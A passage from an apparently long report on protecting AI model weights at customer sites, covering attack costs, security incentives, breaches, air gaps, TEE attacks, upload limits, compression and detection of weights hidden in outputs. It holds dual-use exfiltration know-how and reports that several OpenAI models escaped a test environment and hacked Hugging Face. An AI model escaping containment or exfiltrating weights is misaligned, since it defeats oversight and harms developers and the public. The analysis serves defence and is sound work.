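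At $168 each, 50 runs would cost about $8,400. This is within the $10,000 that RAND allows for an OC2 operation, the work of one capable person over several weeks. With enough computing power, the attacker could run all 50 at once and finish in a day or two. Even a modest attacker could therefore afford the computing needed to try every connected site in a fleet of 50. The cost per success would be higher at sites that resist, and the $8,400 excludes the cost of first getting into each network.

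If an attempt has a 2 percent chance of succeeding at each site, going from five sites to 50 raises the attacker's chance of getting the weights from 10 to 64 percent. The weakest-link rule gives 2 percent in both cases.

Several features of the Zero Energy test made the models' task easier than a real theft. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond to an attack. The software lacked recent patches, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that helps protect passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, as Help Net Security reports.

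AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. An ordinary criminal would have to trick the public version into helping or obtain a capable model without safeguards. A stolen copy would serve that purpose, so the theft of one powerful model could make it easier to steal the next.

An attacker who gained control of a Windows network would still have to find the two terabytes of weights, obtain them in decrypted form and send them out unnoticed. An AI model attacking over a network can't reach a properly disconnected site or carry a drive past the guards. Automation therefore increases the number of attempts mainly at connected sites and does little to increase burglaries.

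The Jakarta Post quotes AISI's view that the test results are "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

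Haigh also advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. RAND's 2024 benchmarks allow 21 days for installing security updates on production systems at SL2, and seven days for critical updates at SL3. A site that meets those benchmarks may no longer stop the attackers the benchmarks were written for, because the attackers have become faster. RAND expected its benchmarks to need correction over time. A customer's rating from the start of a three-year contract could be out of date well before the contract ends.

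The all-or-nothing results on Zero Energy also matter for the k-attempt model. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from repeated attempts, and the newer models didn't need them. If many sites have similar networks, the same model may succeed at nearly all of them or at none, so it would be a mistake to treat 50 automated attempts as independent. The fleet's risk could then jump when a new model comes out, even if nothing changes at the sites.

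Defenders can use AI agents too. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a study of simulated networks defended by AI agents, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent, depending on the scenario. At 55 percent, an attacker who made two independent attempts would have about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In several scenarios, a small model running on local hardware did as well as a frontier model, which is encouraging for sites that can't connect to an outside service.

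AISI has also used models to look for mistakes in its own systems, and in two weeks its staff found and fixed several real problems in a test version of its research platform. A developer could run the same kind of search at every customer's site and repair the weakest sites before an attacker finds them, but it would need permission from each customer to attack their network.

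## Do customers guard the weights better or worse than the developer does?

Some customers are better equipped than the developer to keep thieves out, but nearly all have less reason to protect the weights. A bank whose copy is stolen can go on using the model, while the developer loses sales and the public is exposed to any misuse by the thief. A defense ministry may still guard its copy well, because it applies strict security to everything in the building.

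### Why a customer spends too little

The book chapter *Economics* dates the study of this problem to about 2000, when researchers began to blame many security failures on wrong incentives rather than technical errors. The underlying theory of public goods is older. A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they contributed, so people tend to contribute too little. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the group may get the sum of its members' contributions, only the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule), or only the largest (the best-shot rule).

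He found that the shortfall tends to be much smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum. If a dike is only as high as its lowest stretch, a farmer who neglects his stretch can't rely on his neighbors to make up for it. The weakest-link rule therefore doesn't by itself explain why a customer would neglect security.

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems. In its model, each party weighs the cost of its own effort against what it gains if the system works. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of the whole system, because the others gain nothing by doing more. If all parties have the same costs and benefits, they can settle on the level that is best for the group, whatever its size. If their costs differ, Varian finds that reliability falls as the group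 grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with a very high cost of effort.

Suppose x units of effort reduce the chance of theft to e^(−x). A party that would lose v in a theft and pays c per unit of effort stops adding effort when the chance of theft falls to c/v. If a unit costs 1, a developer with 100 to lose stops at 1 percent, and a customer with 5 to lose stops at 20 percent. Under the weakest-link rule, the chance of theft is then 20 percent, but the level that minimizes their combined spending and expected losses is about 1.9 percent.

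In this model, the developer should also lower its own security to 20 percent, since anything better is wasted, but that would be bad advice for a real fleet, where many attackers can try more than one place.

### Two banks with the same model

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) study cases where one party's exposure weakens another's reason to invest in security. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still load a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Screening therefore reduces an airline's risk by less when other airlines neglect it.

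Their numerical example also applies to two banks with connected computer systems. Each bank would lose 1,000 (in thousands of dollars, say) if an intruder reached its customer data. An unprotected bank has a 20 percent chance of an intrusion that starts on its own machines. Each bank also has a 10 percent chance of an intrusion through the other if the other is unprotected. Protection costs 185 and stops only intrusions that start on the bank's own machines. A second intrusion adds no loss. The table gives each bank's expected cost.

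| | Bank B protects itself | Bank B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A protects itself | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| Bank A does not | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

Bank A saves 15 by protecting itself if B is protected, but loses 5 if B isn't. So neither bank will change alone when both are protected or both are unprotected, even though each pays 95 more when both are unprotected. To start protecting itself, each unprotected bank needs only a credible assurance that the other will too. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that regulation or an industry association could provide it.

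The analogy fails for model weights because most of the loss falls on the developer and the public. Suppose a theft of the weights costs each of the two banks 50, the developer 2,000 and the public 3,000, or 5,100 in all. An unprotected site again has a 20 percent chance of theft, and protection still costs 185. A theft from either bank exposes the same model, so it harms both banks even if their systems aren't connected.

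If B is protected, protecting A reduces A's expected loss by only 10. If B is unprotected, protecting A lowers the chance of at least one theft from 36 to 20 percent, which is worth 8 to A. With nine unprotected banks besides A, it is worth 1.3. Kunreuther and Heal describe this decline, and in their model of a computer network the incentive approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. But A would not pay 185 even for the full benefit of 10, so assurances about the other banks cannot change its decision. When B is protected, protecting A is worth 1,020 to everyone combined. The main problem is therefore that A bears so little of the loss, and the behavior of other customers makes this only somewhat worse.

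A security measure can benefit other people far more than the person who pays for it. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study by Ayres and Levitt of LoJack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. LoJack deters car theft in general because thieves can't tell which cars have it, and the owners who install it receive less than 10 percent of the total benefit. A visible burglar alarm may only send the burglar to another house. That still protects the homeowner, but a developer gains nothing if a thief avoids one bank that has its model installed and steals the same weights from another.

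The developer in the example has a reason to pay for the bank's protection, which would cost 185 and save the developer 400. But it would pay no more than 400 for protection worth 1,020 to everyone combined, so the public can't rely on the developer's incentives either. The developer would also need to check that the bank spent the money on protecting the weights.

A contract could instead make the bank pay for any theft from its site, but it would be difficult to prove where the theft happened. Kunreuther and Heal note that after the Lockerbie bombing, forensic experts needed many months to establish which bag had destroyed the plane and where it had come from. If 50 sites hold identical copies, a leaked file may not show which site it came from.

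Varian adds that strict liability, under which a party pays for a failure even if it was careful, doesn't generally work under the weakest-link rule. A developer that was sure of full compensation would have less reason to guard its own copies. He recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall short of it pay. For a bank, the standard would have to be specific enough for a judge to tell whether the bank had met it.

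### What a ministry or large bank may do better

A customer that would lose little from a theft of the weights may still lose a lot from the same break-in if the intruder also takes its data. Suppose an intruder who reached the weights would also cost bank A 1,000 by taking its customer data. Protecting the server would then save the bank 210 and cost 185, so the bank would do it out of self-interest.

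This works for measures that protect both the data and the weights, such as guards, timely patches and strong passwords. It doesn't work for measures that protect the weights from the bank's own administrators, who may need access to the bank's data to do their jobs. Backups can even increase the risk of theft, since they protect the bank's records but may add copies of the weights.

Among customers, defense agencies come closest to having the security the developer needs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) concludes that protecting AI companies' research ideas from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, compartmentalized supply chains, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need government support. An intelligence agency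 may already have many of them, whereas a young AI company would have to persuade researchers to accept restrictions that competitors don't impose.

Some customers have their own reasons to isolate a model. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI systems partly because cloud-based models raise concerns about privacy and control over data. A ministry that disconnects a model to keep its questions secret also makes the weights harder to steal remotely, even if it doesn't care about the developer's losses.

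Vetting is less of an advantage than it seems, because vetted staff can still become spies. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001 because she opposed US policy in Central America. Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's security levels, says in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that spies often invent a cause to suit the person they want to recruit. They might tell someone who wants AI to be open to all that copying the weights would help.

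Nevo adds that a recruit's colleagues usually suspect something, so it matters a great deal whether they report it. Staff at a defense agency may be trained to report anyone who asks about military plans, but may not find it suspicious when a colleague copies a commercial model. The developer's staff are more likely to understand how valuable the model's weights are.

### Breaches at AI developers and at their most careful customers

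Attackers have broken into leading AI developers several times in 2026. In May, CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) described a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud that reached both Mistral and OpenAI. The attackers hid password-stealing code in software packages that programmers use, including TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications. They took about 5 gigabytes of internal code from Mistral through a developer's infected device and offered nearly 450 repositories for sale for $25,000.

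Mistral said that the code was not from its core repositories and that the attackers had not compromised its research environments. The amount of data stolen also suggests that it did not include a large model, since even the smallest file in the 2024 Mistral leak was 25.5 gigabytes. At OpenAI, the same campaign compromised two employees' systems, which had access to a limited set of internal code. The attackers obtained some credentials, but CNews reported that nobody had yet used them in new attacks.

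In late July, three researchers from the Indian security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI accounts through a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software that runs the company's community forum. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 helped them find the flaw but failed to exploit it. Anthropic released Opus 5 that night, and by the next day the team had access to users' ChatGPT accounts. Some of these accounts belonged to OpenAI employees and were connected to internal email. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the team also reached the company's code.

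The researchers were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI, and nothing suggests that they got close to accessing the weights. But one of them, Mohan Pedhapati, told CBS News that the attack took less than three days and would have taken him two to three months without Claude. He thinks many AI companies' security is too weak for how powerful their models are. That same month, several of OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, as Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* describes.

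The customers with the strictest security have had breaches too, some with worse consequences. RAND attributes a 2008 infection at the US Department of Defense to a USB device found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East. The malicious program, Agent.btz, led to the creation of US Cyber Command. Attackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to break into the Office of Personnel Management, which holds background checks on federal employees, and reached tens of millions of records. Other attackers planted code in software from SolarWinds, a supplier, and used it to reach the Pentagon and the government's cybersecurity agency. Nevo says most US national security agencies have failed to prevent breaches.

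These examples can't show which side is safer. The Pentagon is far larger than OpenAI, has been a target for decades and may keep some of its breaches secret. The AI developers' breaches are all from a single year. Verizon's figures for banks can't show this either, because they cover only organizations that had a breach.

At both AI developers and government agencies, attackers came in through suppliers' software or stolen credentials. A ministry that runs a model on an isolated network would be less exposed to the Discourse attack, because its machines wouldn't need a connection to a public forum, but it would remain exposed to infected software updates and dishonest staff. An ordinary company seems to have no advantage over the developer, because it uses much of the same connected software and its security team is less likely to regard the weights as the most valuable thing it protects.

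### How much an isolated network helps

One expert gave RAND an estimate of about 300 unintended communications a year, but the figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear how many classified networks it covers. A single network would have had nearly six a week, while 1,000 networks would each have averaged one about every three years. The expert also didn't say how long the connections lasted or whether an attacker used any of them.

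How long a connection lasts matters because the weights are so large. A one-hour connection at 100 megabits per second could carry only about 2 percent of the hypothetical two-terabyte model, though at 10 gigabits per second it could carry all of it. An attacker would also need a program already running inside the network to use the connection when it appeared. RAND suggests that capable attackers can create an opportunity by disrupting an important service, in the hope that staff will connect outside equipment to repair it.

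Attackers usually cross an air gap with USB drives. An attacker infects an engineer's ordinary computer, and the malicious program copies itself onto a drive that the engineer then plugs into the isolated system. There, the program can copy data onto the next drive that someone takes out. The security company ESET, which RAND cites, counted 17 sets of malicious software that used USB devices in this way over 15 years and suspected state involvement in all of them. Almost half ran automatically when someone plugged in the drive. Many operated for years before anyone detected them, so others may still be undetected.

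Past attacks on isolated networks are strong evidence that states can get into them, but weaker evidence that states can get a large model out. The most famous example is Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. RAND cites a report that the operation involved several front companies and attacks on five suppliers to get one mechanic with a USB drive into the plant. But Stuxnet was built to destroy machines and didn't need to copy terabytes of data out. If a hidden program could put 100 gigabytes on each outgoing drive, removing a two-terabyte model would take 20 trips, or five if it were first compressed to 500 gigabytes.

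Researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers as ultrasound from a speaker or as radio waves from a cable. Many experts consider such side channels too slow to carry a full set of weights. They could leak a decryption key, which is small, but the thief would still need the encrypted files.

Nevo says an air gap makes theft a lot harder but is "definitely not impenetrable". It probably stops most remote criminals. It does much less against an insider with a portable drive, and nothing against the people who control the building. A customer's guards also protect the weights only as long as their commanders want them to. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, according to RAND, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

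Because the developer can't monitor an isolated site remotely, it depends on the customer's security staff to report an attack, and a defense agency might keep the details secret. Whether isolation is worth this loss of visibility depends on how far it lowers the risk of theft. As an illustration, suppose a connected site has a 2 percent yearly risk of theft and the developer discovers half of all thefts, which leaves a 1 percent chance of an undiscovered theft. If isolation cuts the risk to 0.5 percent but the developer then discovers only one theft in ten, that chance falls to 0.45 percent. If isolation cuts the risk only to 1.5 percent, at the same discovery rate, the chance rises to 1.35 percent. Isolation makes theft less likely in both cases, but the developer is less likely to discover a theft that does occur and warn its other sites.

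### A safer site still adds risk

Even if a ministry guards the weights ten times as well as the developer, giving it a copy makes theft more likely unless that copy replaces one somewhere else.

The table uses illustrative yearly theft risks of 5 percent for the developer's own systems, 1 percent for a cloud data center and 0.5 percent for the ministry, with the risks assumed to be independent.

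| Places that hold the weights | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Developer and cloud data center | 6.0% |
| Developer, cloud data center and ministry | 6.4% |
| Developer and ministry | 5.5% |
| Ministry alone | 0.5% |

Adding the ministry raises the risk by about half a point, and moving the cloud copy to the ministry lowers it by about as much. The large reduction in the last row would require the developer to give up its own copy, which it normally needs for research, updates and its other customers.

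Most on-premises deployments add a copy of the weights without removing one elsewhere. When a bank stops using Claude over the internet and installs it in its own machine room, the data center it used before continues to serve the model to other customers. The bank's security affects how much theft risk the new copy adds, but can't bring the total risk below what it was before.

Replacement is more plausible among customers' own sites. Suppose five public authorities each hold a copy, and each site has a 1 percent yearly risk of theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 4.9 percent. If the authorities erase those copies and share one installation with a 0.5 percent risk, that chance falls by about nine-tenths. The shared site would have more users and might attract more attacks, so its risk could be higher than that of a site serving one authority. Sharing would still reduce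 the overall risk unless the shared site's risk reached 4.9 percent.

A developer that counts a copy as replaced should check that the old site has also erased its backups and test versions. Closing one of several data centers reduces the risk of theft less if the same administrators still run the others.

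## How far can encryption, sealed hardware and monitoring lower the risk at each site?

Technical protections can stop most remote thieves and many dishonest administrators, but someone who can open the server and work on it undisturbed can defeat several of these protections. Some also depend on the same chips or software at every site, so a single flaw can weaken security at all of them.

Disk encryption, the simplest protection, covers stored files but not weights in use. If every site has its own key, a lost key exposes only that site's files.

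### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model runs. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the hardware whose memory the operating system and its administrators cannot read. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE can keep a cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes. On a customer's premises, the developer uses it to hide the weights from whoever runs the machine. A typical system works in four steps:

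1. The developer delivers the weights encrypted and keeps the key on its own server.
2. When the machine starts, the TEE computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with an attestation key, which only genuine hardware should hold. The signed statement is an attestation.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both are correct, it releases the decryption key in a form that only this TEE can open.
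4. The TEE decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the accelerators over an encrypted link.

This could stop all 14 administrators with full control at the imaginary bank described earlier, and any hacker who stole their passwords, from reading the weights. They could still switch the machine off or copy the encrypted files. But an attestation only proves which program is running, and an attacker may find a flaw in the approved program.

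RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step in protecting weights, and it is part of the SL4 benchmark. RAND's version is stricter than the four steps above. The TEE must generate the key itself and never release it, run only audited and signed code, output only the model's answers, and resist physical attack.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the delay added by the protection at roughly 10 to 20 percent. It also notes that the accelerator's own memory holds the weights unencrypted, even in its protected mode. The hardware controls which programs may read that memory, but this doesn't stop someone who can probe the chip directly. Such probing is harder than tapping ordinary memory because manufacturers build the accelerator's memory into the same package as the chip.

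### Three physical attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD processors. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, while WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Type of memory | TEEs affected |
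|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | About $1,000 | DDR5 (newer) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. An attacker can work out some of the contents because the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. Battering RAM interferes with the memory instead. KU Leuven says that Intel and AMD made software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team but that the underlying hardware remained exposed.

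The most serious result for a developer is the theft of attestation keys. With a stolen key, any hacker can pose as genuine SGX hardware, according to WireTap (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). In the four-step system, the developer's server could then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. TEE.fail extends the problem to accelerators. According to SecurityWeek, Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the Intel or AMD processor, so breaking that virtual machine's protection also breaks the accelerator's attestation. TEE.fail obtained some of its keys from fully updated machines, The Hacker News reports, so prompt patching would not have prevented the attack.

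A developer can limit the damage by releasing keys only to machines it has registered, rather than to any machine with a genuine chip. An attacker would then need the attestation key of a registered machine. Without this restriction, he could buy a server of the same type and attack it at home.

Intel replied that its security promises don't cover these physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix. It is unclear whether any hardware released in 2026 prevents such attacks. Jain and colleagues write that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protected area to a full rack of accelerators, but they still consider accelerator memory exposed to physical probing. None of the three attacks targeted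 Nitro, the isolation hardware in AWS AI Factories, so they are not direct evidence about its security.

### Why physical access matters more in a customer's building

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. That is reasonable in a cloud data center, where the provider decides who enters and its customers never touch the machines. But when the model is installed in a customer's building, the people the developer wants to keep from the weights may have physical access to the machines.

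According to Schneier on Security, TEE.fail also requires control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. At the imaginary bank, one system administrator with a badge for the server room might have both that control and physical access. The attack would be harder if a cloud provider ran the same chips, because it would take either a provider's administrator working with someone who could get into the server room, or an outsider who had hacked the machine and got into the building.

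Theft is hardest to prevent when the customer itself wants the weights, because it can turn off its own cameras, give its engineers months with the machine, and practice on an identical server.

For SL5, RAND proposes a sealed device like a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which companies keep their most important cryptographic keys. The device would hold the weights as well as the keys. It would let the model answer requests and undergo limited further training, but would have no function for exporting the weights. RAND considers this design far more robust than its other measures, but such devices had not yet been developed in 2024.

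A sealed device would protect against cleaners, repair technicians and anyone with only a few minutes alone in the room. It would be less effective against a state that could take one apart in a laboratory. If every site used the same design, a method that defeated one device could work at all of them. Sealing would also prevent the bank's technicians from opening the box to replace a failed part.

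### One flaw in every protected machine

Some attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) need only software. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which defeated part of AMD's protection in 2023, and two attacks on Intel's TDX in 2024. It also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google found that AMD chips could accept malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. Flaws like these may affect every site with the same chips, so a single flaw could lead to thefts across the fleet.

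The danger is greatest if a developer relies on the protection to justify adding customers. Suppose, for illustration, that confidential computing cuts each site's yearly theft risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the developer grows from ten sites to 50. The yearly chance of a theft from at least one site falls from 9.6 to 4.9 percent while the protection works. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance each year that somebody finds a flaw that disables the protection everywhere. In a year when that happens, each site's risk returns to 1 percent, and the chance of at least one theft is 39.5 percent.

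Averaged over years with and without such a flaw, the aggregate risk is 8.3 percent, only slightly lower than for ten unprotected sites. If attackers hurried to use the flaw and the risk per site rose to 5 percent in that year, the average would be 13.6 percent, higher than for the ten unprotected sites.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that weights differ from secrets such as emails and source code because the files are so large. A low enough limit could stop an attacker with complete control of the servers from stealing a whole model, and a limit on total uploads is relatively simple to enforce.

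RAND's benchmark for security level 3 (SL3) gives an example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for researchers who run their own code on the weights. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model. At SL4, a limit applies to every connection between the protected machines and the outside world, for example a total of 5 percent of the model's size per year. Hardware must enforce this limit, for instance through a cable that cannot carry more, so that an attacker who takes over the software can't raise it.

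These limits are for one organization, and a fleet also needs a limit on the total output of all its sites. Suppose an attacker breaks into 50 sites through their shared management software and copies a different part of the model from each. At 400 KB an hour per site, the attacker could collect 175 GB in a year, or 17.5 percent of a one-terabyte model. If each site had the looser limit of 5 percent a year, the attacker could copy the entire model from 20 sites in a year.

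To keep the fleet's total at 3.5 GB a year, the developer would have to divide the 400 KB an hour among the 50 sites, giving each 8 KB. At six bytes per English word, that is about 1,300 words an hour, which would be useless to a large bank. Even the full 400 KB an hour might be too little for one site. A thousand employees who each received ten pages of text a day would need about 30 megabytes (MB) a day, and the limit allows 9.6 MB. Compressing the answers would help, and the developer could give busy sites a larger share. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too, with some considering such limits extremely useful and easy to live with and others thinking them ineffective and very disruptive.

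Where the limit applies also matters. If it covers only the bank's internet connection, employees can receive as many answers as they like inside the building, but an insider can copy the weights to a laptop and walk out. To stop that, the limit must sit between the protected machines and the bank's own network. Even there, it won't stop someone who reads the weights directly from the hardware or who takes a disk and has its key.

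RAND's SL5 benchmark allows up to 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network, in all forms combined. That adds up to 600 GB a year, more than half of a one-terabyte model. The benchmark relies on several people reviewing each transfer, so a customer that adopted the 50 GB limit without the reviews would gain much less protection.

### Compression makes the limits weaker

A thief can compress the model before moving it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that weights can shrink much further than normal use allows if the thief uses computing power to restore the model afterward.

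Their best result is for Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They report compressing it 16-fold, with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, falling from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. The compressed model used 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to 14-fold compression if the original used 16 bits. The larger Qwen2-7B lost more, although the researchers also did much less to restore it. Its score fell from 70.5 to 65.5 percent at about 5-fold compression and to 48.5 percent at about 10-fold.

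Compressing Llama-3-70B 160-fold might also be possible, but the only evidence is that the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals. The restored model was not fully tested to see whether it kept its abilities. Frontier models are far larger than any of these models, so the effect of such compression on them is uncertain.

The next table applies these ratios to a one-terabyte model with a limit of 400 KB an hour at each site. It assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance and, in the last column, controls all 50 sites.

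| Compression | Amount to move | Time from one site | Time from 50 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 GB | 285 years | 5.7 years |
| 4-fold | 250 GB | 71 years | 17 months |
| 16-fold | 62.5 GB | 18 years | 4.3 months |
| 160-fold (speculative) | 6.25 GB | 21 months | 13 days |

A limit that looks very safe at one site may be too loose when the model is installed at many. RAND advised developers to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of the size of its files. The result for the small Qwen model suggests this margin may not be enough.

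Compressing a stolen model helps a remote thief most, since an insider who can carry out a drive has little need for it. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker can't carry one out. Compression also uses computing power on the machines that hold the model, which the operator might notice. Brown and colleagues tried training a model to be harder to compress, but this raised the cost to the thief by only 3 to 10 percent.

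### Checking answers for hidden weights

Even if a site sends out only the model's answers, an attacker who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in them. He might, for example, encode the data in the model's choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this by checking the answers on a second server.

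A model picks each word partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second server given the same request and seed should therefore produce almost the same answer. Small differences in hardware and rounding can still change a word, so the system estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each word and flags those that are too unlikely. An attacker trying to hide stolen data in the model's word choices can then use only choices that look like ordinary rounding differences.

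The researchers tested the method on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, it reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent, which slows a theft more than 200-fold. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a very busy server would take over 200 days instead of about one. If the thief could first compress the model 16-fold, it would take about 12 days.

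The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another, which would mean either 10,000 or 100 false alarms in a million checks. The second server adds to the cost, although checking a finished answer is typically three to ten times as fast as writing it.

The method is awkward for on-premises deployment because the second server must be trustworthy and needs its own copy of the weights. If the developer runs it elsewhere, the bank has to send its requests and answers out of the building, which on-premises deployment was supposed to avoid. If the second server is also at the bank, it needs protection from the same administrators as the first. It would also have to run different software, or one flaw might let an attacker control both. The method also doesn't detect someone who copies the weights from memory or a disk without using the model's answers.

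### Scattering or splitting the weights

Programs that run language models normally place the weights in large, orderly blocks of memory, so a thief who taps the hardware can tell from the layout which pieces belong together. Jain and colleagues' CloakLM scatters the weights across the accelerator's memory and can move them again while the model runs. It also adds meaningless traffic to the link between processor and accelerator to slow copying.

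Researchers tested CloakLM on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 3 models with 14 and 30 billion, running on Nvidia L40S accelerators. In about eight hours, they could reconstruct up to 11 GB of a model from copied memory without CloakLM, but not even 64 MB with it. The models answered as fast as before if CloakLM moved the weights only occasionally. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which would add about 37 minutes for a two-terabyte model if that rate held.

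The study's other attack taps the link to the accelerator, but the researchers simulated the equipment and tried to recover only a small image classifier. CloakLM also leaves the weights unencrypted, and it aims to make theft harder rather than impossible. It assumes the host machine is trustworthy. An administrator who controls the host can look up where the pieces are, so CloakLM offers no protection against the 14 administrators at the imaginary bank. It suits hardware run by a cloud provider, where a technician may touch the machine but has no login. Each machine uses its own random arrangement of the pieces, so learning one doesn't help a thief at the next site.

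Another option is to keep part of the model out of the customer's reach. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose sealing a few layers in protected hardware and leaving the rest open, so a bank can still adapt the model to its own data. A thief who copied the open layers would have to use the model's answers to train replacements for the sealed ones.

Protection depends heavily on which layers the developer seals. On Llama2-70B, sealing only the last layer let the researchers build a nearly complete imitation. Sealing the first two layers protected the model about as well as sealing all of it, while leaving it almost as easy to adapt. They also tested four smaller models, with 1.3 to 7 billion weights, and trained the imitation on 51,000 examples. A state could collect many more, so the result is weak evidence of how long the sealed layers would protect a model from a determined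 attacker.

Splitting the model also means that a breach at one site weakens protection at the others. If all 50 sites have the same layers sealed, anyone who extracts them from one protected chip can combine them with the open layers stolen from any other site to get the whole model. The developer could instead keep those layers in its own data center, so that no customer holds the whole model. But each token of an answer would then require an exchange over the network. If each exchange added 20 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would take 20 seconds longer. The bank would also have to send out information derived from its requests, and a disconnected site couldn't use the model at all.

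### Marks that show where a copy came from

A tracing mark is a watermark that differs from site to site, so the developer can tell from a leaked file which customer lost the model. The developer could then investigate one site instead of 50. Employees who know about the marks may also be less likely to leak a copy.

Brown and colleagues consider marking the weights the most promising of the defenses they studied. Their mark holds 128 bits, enough to record the time and the server or data center, and takes a tenth of a second to compute on an Nvidia A100 once the weights are loaded. They could still read the whole mark without errors after training the model on a further 1.2 million tokens. They marked only one layer and did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. A thief might find the marks by comparing copies from two sites.

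Marks are most useful after a public leak, because the developer has no file to examine if the thief keeps the weights secret. Even a readable mark identifies only a site or a machine, so the developer would still need the bank's records to find out which employee or intruder took the copy.

The same study tested another way of making copies differ, in which the defender regularly rewrites the weights without changing the model's answers. The hope is that pieces stolen at different times won't fit together. If each site had its own version, this might also stop a thief from combining pieces from 50 sites. But the researchers found an easy way around it for a single layer. Recovering a whole model seemed much harder, so the method might delay a thief, but a developer shouldn't raise its data limits because of it.

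### What revoking a key cannot do

A developer that distrusts a site can refuse to release the key the next time the machine requests it. The encrypted files are then useless there unless someone has kept the old key or a decrypted copy. A machine that is already running may keep working until it restarts or its permission expires. For a disconnected site, the developer has to build the expiry date into the hardware beforehand.

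Revocation can also interrupt a slow theft. If a data limit means copying the model would take a year, and the developer notices after three months, closing the site leaves the thief with about a quarter of the model. That part may still be valuable, but losing it is much better than losing the whole model.

Once someone has a complete, unencrypted copy of the model, no key can affect it. The thief can run it without contacting the developer's server, and changing the key at the site only protects the files still there. Separate keys for each site don't help either, because every file decrypts to the same model. Revoking the keys at the other 49 sites would cut off paying customers without stopping the thief.

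## Which models should be allowed on customer premises, and at how many sites?

A developer should install a model at a new site only if the benefit exceeds the expected harm, which is the added chance of theft multiplied by the harm a theft would do. By this test, an outdated small model could go to hundreds of ordinary server rooms, while a model that could help design a biological weapon might be too dangerous for even one.

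### Is one more site worth the risk?

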